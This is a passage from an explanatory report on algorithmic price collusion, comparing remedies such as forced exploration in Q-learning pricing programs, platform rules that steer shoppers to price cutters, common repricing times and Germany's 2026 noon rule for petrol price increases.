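Noise also has to be unpredictable. When demand shocks tended to persist from one period to the next, the index rose to 0.87. A regulator who used the same random error for several days might therefore achieve little.

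The noise in these experiments was in the market itself, so it affected the sellers' profits as well as their information. Noise in a data feed would leave each seller's own profit figures accurate, and might disrupt collusion even less.

### Making programs keep exploring

Forced exploration has better evidence, at least for programs that reach high prices by mistake. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) begins by analysing two Q-learning programs without memory that choose between a high and a low price. If both explore at a constant rate for ever, they do not learn to keep the high price. If they come to rate the high price above the low one and exploration then fades too fast, they never correct the mistake.

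The two-price market shows why the exploration rate matters. Suppose two simple programs both charge 1.925. Each keeps an estimate of what each price earns and gives every new result a weight of 15%. Their estimate for the low price is still 0.2229, from when both charged it. Undercutting would now earn 0.3679, but a program must try the low price nine or ten times before its estimate overtakes that of the high price, and only half of its random choices are low.

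| Exploration rate | Periods until undercutting looks better | Time at one price change every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 180 | Two days |
| 1% | About 2,000 | Three weeks |
| 0.1% | About 20,000 | Seven months |

If exploration ends before then, the program never finds out.

Abada and colleagues also simulated Q-learning programs that remembered one period and chose how much to produce. Cooperation fell as the final exploration rate rose from 0.1% to 1% and then to 10%. In their published abstract, they write that more thorough exploration made such programs play "more competitively". Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) summarise the finding more strongly in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, saying that there is no collusion once exploration is large enough.

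This seems to contradict Calzolari and colleagues, whose programs earned more when they explored more. But exploration in those experiments always faded towards zero, so more exploration meant longer training before prices settled. A rule that only lengthened training could therefore raise prices, while a rule that set a permanent minimum level of exploration might lower them.

Even this distinction depends on the program. Douglas and colleagues studied one that picks prices at random for a fixed number of periods, then commits to whichever has earned more on average. With the profits of the two-price market, their approximation puts the chance that both sellers commit to the high price at about 3% after 50 random periods and 0.1% after 100. Lengthening the random phase is therefore enough to make collusion unlikely for this program. For programs whose exploration fades gradually, they found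 that more exploration could promote collusion.

A token amount of randomness is unlikely to break collusion. When Douglas and colleagues added random tie-breaking to an otherwise deterministic program, two copies of it still ended up colluding. They also show that a designer could build a program that always gives every price some minimum probability but may still learn to collude, because its behaviour never settles down. If the law set a minimum level of exploration, regulators would therefore also need to test the resulting prices.

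### Why learning is easier to disrupt than a learned scheme

Programs with memory can learn to keep prices high without making a mistake. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) proves that, under broad conditions, Q-learning programs that remember the last period learn win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that can sustain collusion. Since it's possible that neither program is making an error, forced exploration may have none to correct.

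Mandatory randomness can still prevent algorithms from learning win-stay, lose-shift. Den Boer and colleagues found that in the two-price market, this policy is a best reply only once the rival's exploration rate falls below 29%. A permanent minimum of 30% would therefore keep it from becoming one, but that is three times the highest rate Abada and colleagues tested.

Two programs that have learned to punish price cuts already have a response to an unexpected price. Calvano and colleagues' programs usually returned to high prices within five to seven periods of a forced cut. If a random price sets off a six-period price war once every 100 periods, prices are low only about 6% of the time. If the programs have stopped learning, adding random prices would cause more price wars without changing how the programs respond. If they are still learning, frequent random prices may eventually change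 their estimates of what each price earns, but this isn't guaranteed.

Random variation can even help programs cooperate. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) reports that chance fluctuations in the learning process doubled the final rate of cooperation between programs with one period of memory, to as much as 80%. This shows that not all randomness makes collusion less likely, but it doesn't contradict the case for more exploration, because the effect occurred with a low exploration rate.

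### A regulator in the training phase

A regulator could also take part in the market while programs are learning. Abada and Lambin (2023) tested this in a simulated electricity market, where a few Q-learning programs each ran a fleet of household batteries, buying and selling power to maximise profit. The programs saw only past market prices and their own payoffs, and they quickly began making decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration and find that a suitable intervention during learning can bring prices closer to what is best for society.

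In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early summary of the project, Abada and Lambin report that adding a player whose goal was to maximise social welfare did not significantly reduce collusion. *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, a Harvard thesis, tested such a player in the same model and in a simpler one, and also found that it failed. Abada and Lambin report that a regulated participant, such as the grid operator, did reduce collusion when it actively taught the programs to avoid colluding while they were learning. Giving each small generator its own independent program also made the market more competitive.

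This is good evidence that timing matters, but it isn't evidence for random prices, because the participant acted with a purpose. Electricity also has a grid operator that can trade in the market, but most online shops have nothing similar. And if a firm trains its software privately in a simulator, a regulator who enters the real market arrives too late. RenewEconomy reports that Australia's energy market commission, which is concerned about collusion between battery-trading algorithms, has so far recommended the milder measures of giving the competition authority more information-gathering powers and setting up a joint working group.

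### When the randomness stops

None of these studies imposes randomness on programs, lets them adapt and then removes it. But the standard Q-learning experiments come close to simulating what might happen if a regulator slowly phased out a randomness rule in a real market. In those experiments, exploration fades gradually and the index settles at about 0.85.

Ending mandatory exploration abruptly might be safer in the short run, because programs that had learned to charge competitive prices and then stopped exploring would be unlikely to discover more profitable ones. But their owners could retrain them without the rule. It therefore seems that the requirement would have to be permanent, and its drawbacks would last as long.

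### What it costs

A seller that must charge random prices earns less even in a competitive market. Suppose its rival charges 1.473 and the seller picks one of Calvano and colleagues' 15 prices with equal probability. It earns 0.177 on average in those periods instead of 0.223, or about a fifth less. Its total profit falls by 2% if it randomises in 10% of periods, and by about 7% at 35%, the level that defeats permanent punishment in the table above.

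Buyers may lose as well. The 15 prices average 1.70, so randomising 10% of the time raises a competitive seller's average price from 1.473 to about 1.496, and randomising 35% of the time raises it to about 1.55. Among sellers who charge 1.925, randomising would lower the average. The rule therefore raises prices for customers of competitive sellers while lowering them for customers of collusive ones, and a regulator who can't tell the two markets apart will cause both effects. Drawing only prices below the seller's usual one would spare buyers the increase, but a competitive seller would lose more if some of those prices were below cost.

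Simulations tend to leave out these costs. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) points out that judging programs only after they have finished learning treats exploration as free. Real owners would look for the cheapest way to comply, such as charging their random prices at night, when few people buy.

Owners may have other reasons to change software. Abada and colleagues found that a more sophisticated program, which uses neural networks and adjusts its own exploration, consistently out-earned Q-learning when the two competed. They argue that an owner who sticks with an overly simple program may be tacitly colluding by doing so. Bichler and colleagues found that most of the bandit algorithms they tested reached competitive prices without any rule, and that markets combining different algorithms did so quickly. The main exception occurred when a small number of sellers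 used identical copies of a program with no built-in randomness. A duty on suppliers that sell such a program to competitors would affect far fewer sellers than a general duty, and those suppliers could comply by adding small, independent price variations to each client's copy. That would cost much less than drawing prices from the whole list, though it would do nothing about programs that have learned to punish.

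## Do rules about the market itself last longer?

An online marketplace usually can't inspect its sellers' pricing software, but it decides which sellers a shopper sees. If it shows the cheaper ones first, a price cut wins more sales than before, and a program that learns from its profits can learn this without anyone changing its code. Governments can also change which pricing strategies are profitable by limiting when sellers may change their prices.

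In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) used both theory and Q-learning sellers to compare two ways for a platform to steer shoppers. A rule based only on current prices can fail because the programs learn to share the buyers between them. A rule that also uses past prices disrupts this. The figures below come from their 2020 working paper of the same title and may differ from those in the published article.

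### Showing only the cheapest seller

Suppose the platform in the standard market shows shoppers only the cheaper of the two products, and picks one at random if the prices are equal. Sellers who compete will undercut each other until both charge 1.00, their cost. Shoppers lose a choice but pay much less, and their consumer surplus, the benefit beyond the price they pay, rises from 0.715 to 1.005 per period.

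Colluding sellers have a better response. With only one product on show, the most profitable price is about 1.80, which earns 0.552 per period. The sellers can take turns charging slightly less, so that each serves the whole market every other period and averages 0.276. That is less than the 0.3375 they earned from colluding without the rule, but more than the 0.223 from competing without it. Shoppers pay 1.80 instead of 1.925, but consumer surplus still falls from 0.327 to 0.291 because the lower price doesn't make up for the missing product.

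The rule makes cheating more tempting, because a seller that undercuts out of turn gets every buyer. If sellers punish cheating by pricing at cost forever, taking turns is stable only with a discount factor of at least 0.62, compared with 0.39 for ordinary collusion without the rule. Sellers who charge equal prices and let the platform choose at random need only 0.50. Software that reprices often would easily meet these thresholds.

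### Protecting the seller that cut its price

The second rule gives the cheapest seller a lasting advantage. Once the platform has shown a seller to shoppers, it keeps showing that seller until the seller raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. If either happens, the platform shows whichever seller is then cheapest.

Suppose the margin is 0.30 and the two sellers are sharing the market at 1.80. The calculation for a seller that considers cheating is as follows:

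1. It charges slightly less than 1.80 out of turn, serves the whole market and earns about 0.552.
2. It now holds the protected place. If its rival starts a price war, it can lower its price to 1.30. The rival would have to charge less than 1.00, its own cost, to take the place back.
3. At 1.30 it earns 0.283 per period for as long as it likes, which is more than the 0.276 it averaged by colluding.

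The cheater therefore comes out ahead even in the periods when its rival is trying to punish it. More patience doesn't help the sellers collude, because cheating brings no later loss. Both sellers want the protected place, and its holder loses the protection if it raises its price, so they should bid the price down to cost from the start. Johnson and colleagues prove this for any discount factor below 1, provided the margin is large enough.

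### What the programs learned

Johnson and colleagues largely followed the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, including the discount factor of 0.95, but their 15 possible prices ran from 1.00 to 2.10. They varied the share of shoppers that the platform steered to a single seller, while the rest saw both products. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and waited for the programs to settle. They repeated the simulations with low differentiation (0.05 instead of 0.25), where shoppers care less about which product they get.

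Without steering, the average price was 1.682 in the standard market and 1.737 in the market with low differentiation. The table compares these prices with those under the simple rule applied to every shopper, and under the protective rule applied to the share of shoppers at which it worked best.

| Differentiation | Rule | Shoppers steered | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
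| 0.25 | Show the cheapest | 100% | −7% | −7% |
| 0.25 | Protect the price cutter | 96% | −18% | +25% |
| 0.05 | Show the cheapest | 100% | −8% | +35% |
| 0.05 | Protect the price cutter | 99% | −15% | +75% |

In the standard market, the simple rule lowered prices slightly but left shoppers worse off, roughly as theory predicts for a cartel. The protective rule lowered the price to about 1.38, below the ordinary competitive price of 1.473. In the published article, Johnson and colleagues explain that such rules make it harder for the programs to rotate demand and split the profit.

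Steering only some shoppers can raise prices instead of lowering them. When products differed little, prices under the simple rule rose as the share of shoppers being steered increased to about a third, then tended to fall as it increased further.

The results also depend on how the programs learn. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 70% of shoppers steered. In the standard market, the simple rule raised consumer surplus in 13% of combinations and the protective rule in 68%. With three sellers, the figures were 0% and 98%. With low differentiation, they were 83% and 80%, but the protective rule produced larger gains.

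Some of the failures happened because the programs couldn't learn what the rule rewarded. When the platform steered every shopper, the seller without the protected place sold nothing at a wide range of prices, so its program couldn't use profit to choose which price to try next, and prices jumped back up. A very large protective margin caused a similar problem, although in theory it should do no harm. The programs also had no information about which of them held the protected place. When the researchers provided it, the best gain in consumer surplus doubled to 50%, and steering every shopper no longer caused a sudden rise in prices. A platform therefore has good reason to tell sellers exactly how such a rule works, which is not true of every remedy.

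Most worryingly, the protective rule didn't raise consumer surplus at any share of steered shoppers when the sellers were very patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. In theory, it should work however patient they are. This result is for the standard market and for programs that didn't know who held the protected place, so the rule might work better with programs that did. But real software that reprices many times a day has a discount factor well above 0.99. The simulations are good evidence that the protective rule is harder to get round than the simple one, but they don't show that it would work at the speed of a real marketplace.

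The programs also started from scratch under each rule, so the experiments did not test the protective rule on sellers that had already learned to collude.

### A platform that learns its own rule

A platform could use software to search for a rule instead of designing one by hand. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) trained a platform to maximise consumer surplus by choosing a threshold price and hiding any seller that charged more. The rule could keep one threshold throughout or change it according to the prices the sellers had just posted.

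In each round of training, the platform kept a rule fixed while two Q-learning sellers adapted to it for 50,000 periods. The platform received a score only after that, based on consumer surplus over the next 30 periods. It then revised the rule, and the sellers resumed exploring. Training took 50 million periods, or about 1,000 rounds.

Under both kinds of threshold rule, the platform ended up displaying both sellers, and each charged the lowest of its five possible prices that covered its costs, about 1.24. Consumer surplus was about 0.94, higher than under either of the rules designed by Johnson and colleagues, partly because shoppers could still choose between two products. Brero and colleagues also tested platforms that received a score in every period, while the sellers were still adjusting, and these did no better than the hand-made protective rule. It seems to matter a great deal whether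 a rule-maker judges a rule before or after the sellers have adapted to it.

The sellers had not finished adapting, though. After 50,000 periods they were still choosing about 60% of their prices at random, and the researchers turned off this random exploration for scoring. The unfinished adaptation probably matters little for a fixed threshold, because a seller that charges more than the threshold sells nothing, so collusion above it can't be profitable. It matters more for thresholds that move with the sellers' prices, because the sellers might eventually learn how to move them.

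If sellers' costs rise above a fixed threshold, none of them can afford to price low enough to be displayed. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' unit cost from 1.00 to 1.38 or 1.67, the fixed threshold reduced consumer surplus to zero. They got better results by making sellers charge random prices 40% of the time during scoring, which trained the platform to handle unexpected prices. The resulting rule allowed higher prices when costs were higher and still held prices down at the original cost.

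That flexibility could let sellers get around the rule. The platform sees prices but not costs, so two sellers who both post high prices look much like two sellers with high costs. The regret audit has the same difficulty. The Q-learning sellers in these experiments didn't exploit the flexibility, but an owner who understood the rule might.

(The five-price market also shows how much the details matter. Here even the simple rule of showing the cheapest seller raised consumer surplus, while with 15 prices and the same differentiation it lowered it.)

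### Making everyone reprice at the same time

The theory that Brown and MacKay tested on online pharmacies suggests a different rule. In their account, prices can rise without collusion when sellers differ in speed, and also when one seller's software is committed to reacting in a fixed way.

Such a commitment can keep prices high. Suppose seller 1's software always charges 0.05 less than seller 2. Seller 2 knows that it can never be the cheaper one, and that any price cut will bring its rival's price down too. It therefore stops trying to win customers from seller 1 and considers only how many buyers will leave the market altogether. In the standard market, its best price is about 1.94, so seller 1 charges 1.89. Seller 2 earns 0.313 and seller 1 earns 0.362, so their average profit is almost exactly the monopoly profit. The software hasn't learned anything, and its rule of always being cheaper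 looks competitive.

MacKay and the legal scholar Samuel Weinstein have proposed two remedies. One is to ban software from using rivals' prices, which has the drawbacks already described. The other, which they prefer for most markets, is to require all sellers to set their prices at the same times, such as 6 a.m. every day. An official could enforce this by checking when prices changed, without examining any software or knowing what a competitive price would be. MacKay and Weinstein accept that sellers would respond more slowly to changes in the market, and that simultaneous pricing might make collusion easier.

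That last risk deserves more weight than they give it, because a common timetable could remove one cause of high prices while making collusion more likely. It would deal with differences in speed, and the sellers who settled at 1.64 and 1.545 in the earlier example would go back to 1.473 if they considered only the current period. But Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to collude while pricing simultaneously, and Conjeaud and colleagues found that some kinds of program stopped colluding only when they repriced at different times.

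A daily timetable also would not make sellers care much less about future profit. Even at an interest rate of 10% a year, tomorrow's profit is worth about 99.97% of today's. Software that always charges 0.05 less than its rival's price from the day before would therefore influence that rival almost as strongly as software that reacts at once.

Perth, in Western Australia, is close to a real test. Its petrol stations announce their prices a day ahead, so they can't react to a rival within the day. Research that Luco cites found that they still learned to coordinate over twelve years.

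### Raising petrol prices only at noon

Germany chose a looser limit. Since April 1, 2026, petrol stations have been allowed to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, but may lower them at any time, as Hesse (2026) explains in *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen*. The rule was supposed to reduce the number of price changes and make the market easier for drivers to follow. Germans call it the "Austrian model", after Austria's limit on daily increases.

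Stations now change their prices less often. Jung and colleagues counted more than 20 changes a day in early 2026, and the German government's first evaluation found six or seven, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. The evaluation also suggests that fuel has probably not become cheaper.

The stations seem to have adjusted by making the one permitted increase larger. Tageblatt's *ADAC* (2026) reports that by June the motoring club ADAC had found a bigger gap than ever between the day's highest and lowest prices. ntv's *12-Uhr-Regel treibt Spritpreisdifferenz auf Rekordniveau* (2026) describes record price jumps for both petrol and diesel. Drivers at least know when to fill up, presumably just before noon, but those who can't wait may now pay more.

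A larger jump makes sense for a station even if it isn't colluding. If its costs rise at 1 p.m., it can't pass the increase on for 23 hours, so it has reason to add a safety margin at noon and cut the price later if it is too high.

The rule may also help stations coordinate. In price cycles like those Klein simulated, neither seller wants to be the first to raise its price. A law that gives every station the same minute for increases removes much of that problem. It also makes a price cut harder to undo. Suppose two stations both charge the monopoly price in the standard market, one cuts to 1.662, and the other matches it. Neither can go back up until noon. If both do so then, and sales are spread evenly over the day, the cut pays only if noon is close enough:

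| Time the rival takes to match the cut | When a cut is profitable |
|---|---|
| 54 minutes | In about the last two and a half hours before noon |
| 5 minutes | In about the last 13 minutes before noon |

The first row uses the average response time that Assad and colleagues estimated for German stations after a break in their behaviour. Faster software would shorten the time during which undercutting is profitable. Real stations do cut their prices during the day, so the threat of a quick response doesn't fully deter them. But the calculation shows why a rule that permits instant cuts but delays increases isn't necessarily good for competition.

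None of the published figures isolates the effect of the rule. The war in Iran was affecting oil prices in 2026, and the government had also introduced a fuel discount, so comparing prices before and after April 1 is a poor guide to what drivers would have paid without the rule. Comparing German margins with those in neighbouring countries over several years would be more useful. Perth's experience suggests that even if results are favourable after six months, it could be too early to conclude that the rule works.

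The rule already has few defenders among those it affects. In a survey by the independent stations' trade association, just over two-thirds of respondents wanted to abolish it completely, according to Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* (2026), and the independents say it pushes prices up. ntv's *Freie Tankstellen wollen Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026) reports that they also complain of rushes followed by idle hours, and of fines caused by technical faults. In September, ADAC called for abolition because fuel had not become cheaper. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026) reports that the state of Schleswig-Holstein then brought the matter to the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, for its session on September 25.

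### Who could impose these rules, and at what cost?

| Rule | Who could impose it | What sellers can no longer do | How they might adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the cheapest seller | A platform | Reach every shopper at a higher price | Take turns at being cheapest |
| Protect the price cutter | A platform | Raise a price without losing protection | None found in theory, but very patient programs still resisted it |
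| Learned threshold | A platform | Sell above the threshold, even if costs rise | Possibly by pricing as if costs were high |
| One repricing time for all | A legislature | React to anything until the next permitted time | Learn to punish price cuts a day later |
| Increases only at noon | A legislature | Pass on higher costs during the day | Raise prices more at noon |

A British market investigation could also lead to any of these kinds of rules. A law on timing can cover sellers that don't use a platform, such as petrol stations, but it treats every seller alike, including those that were already competing. A platform can vary its rule by product and withdraw it quickly if it fails.

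A less obvious problem with the protective rule is that it can keep out more efficient new sellers. Suppose the protected seller charges 1.00 and a newcomer can make the same product for 0.80. With a margin of 0.30, the newcomer would have to charge less than 0.70 to win the place, and would lose money on every sale. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in their *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"*, suggest occasionally suspending the protection at random so that the cheapest seller can win the place. They prove that this can still lead to prices at cost if suspensions are rare and the margin is large.

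Protecting several sellers at once would give shoppers more choice, but it is harder because sellers that stay on show can punish one another. The condition that guarantees prices at cost would require almost 6,000 competing sellers in the standard market for the platform to show two of them. Prices might fall with far fewer sellers, but this isn't guaranteed.

A platform may not want lower prices. Many marketplaces take a share of each seller's revenue, and in the simulations both steering rules reduced revenue per shopper. Lower prices might attract more shoppers, but in the standard market the protective rule would make up the lost revenue only if each 1% increase in consumer surplus brought in about 2% more shoppers. With low differentiation, 0.3% more would be enough. A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale has more to gain from lower prices, because it earns more whenever sellers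 sell more units.

Johnson and colleagues don't argue that governments should force platforms to promote competition. A government that did so would need to word the rule carefully. If the rule only required a marketplace to favour cheap sellers, the marketplace could comply by showing the cheapest one, and the sellers' programs could still take turns being the cheapest.
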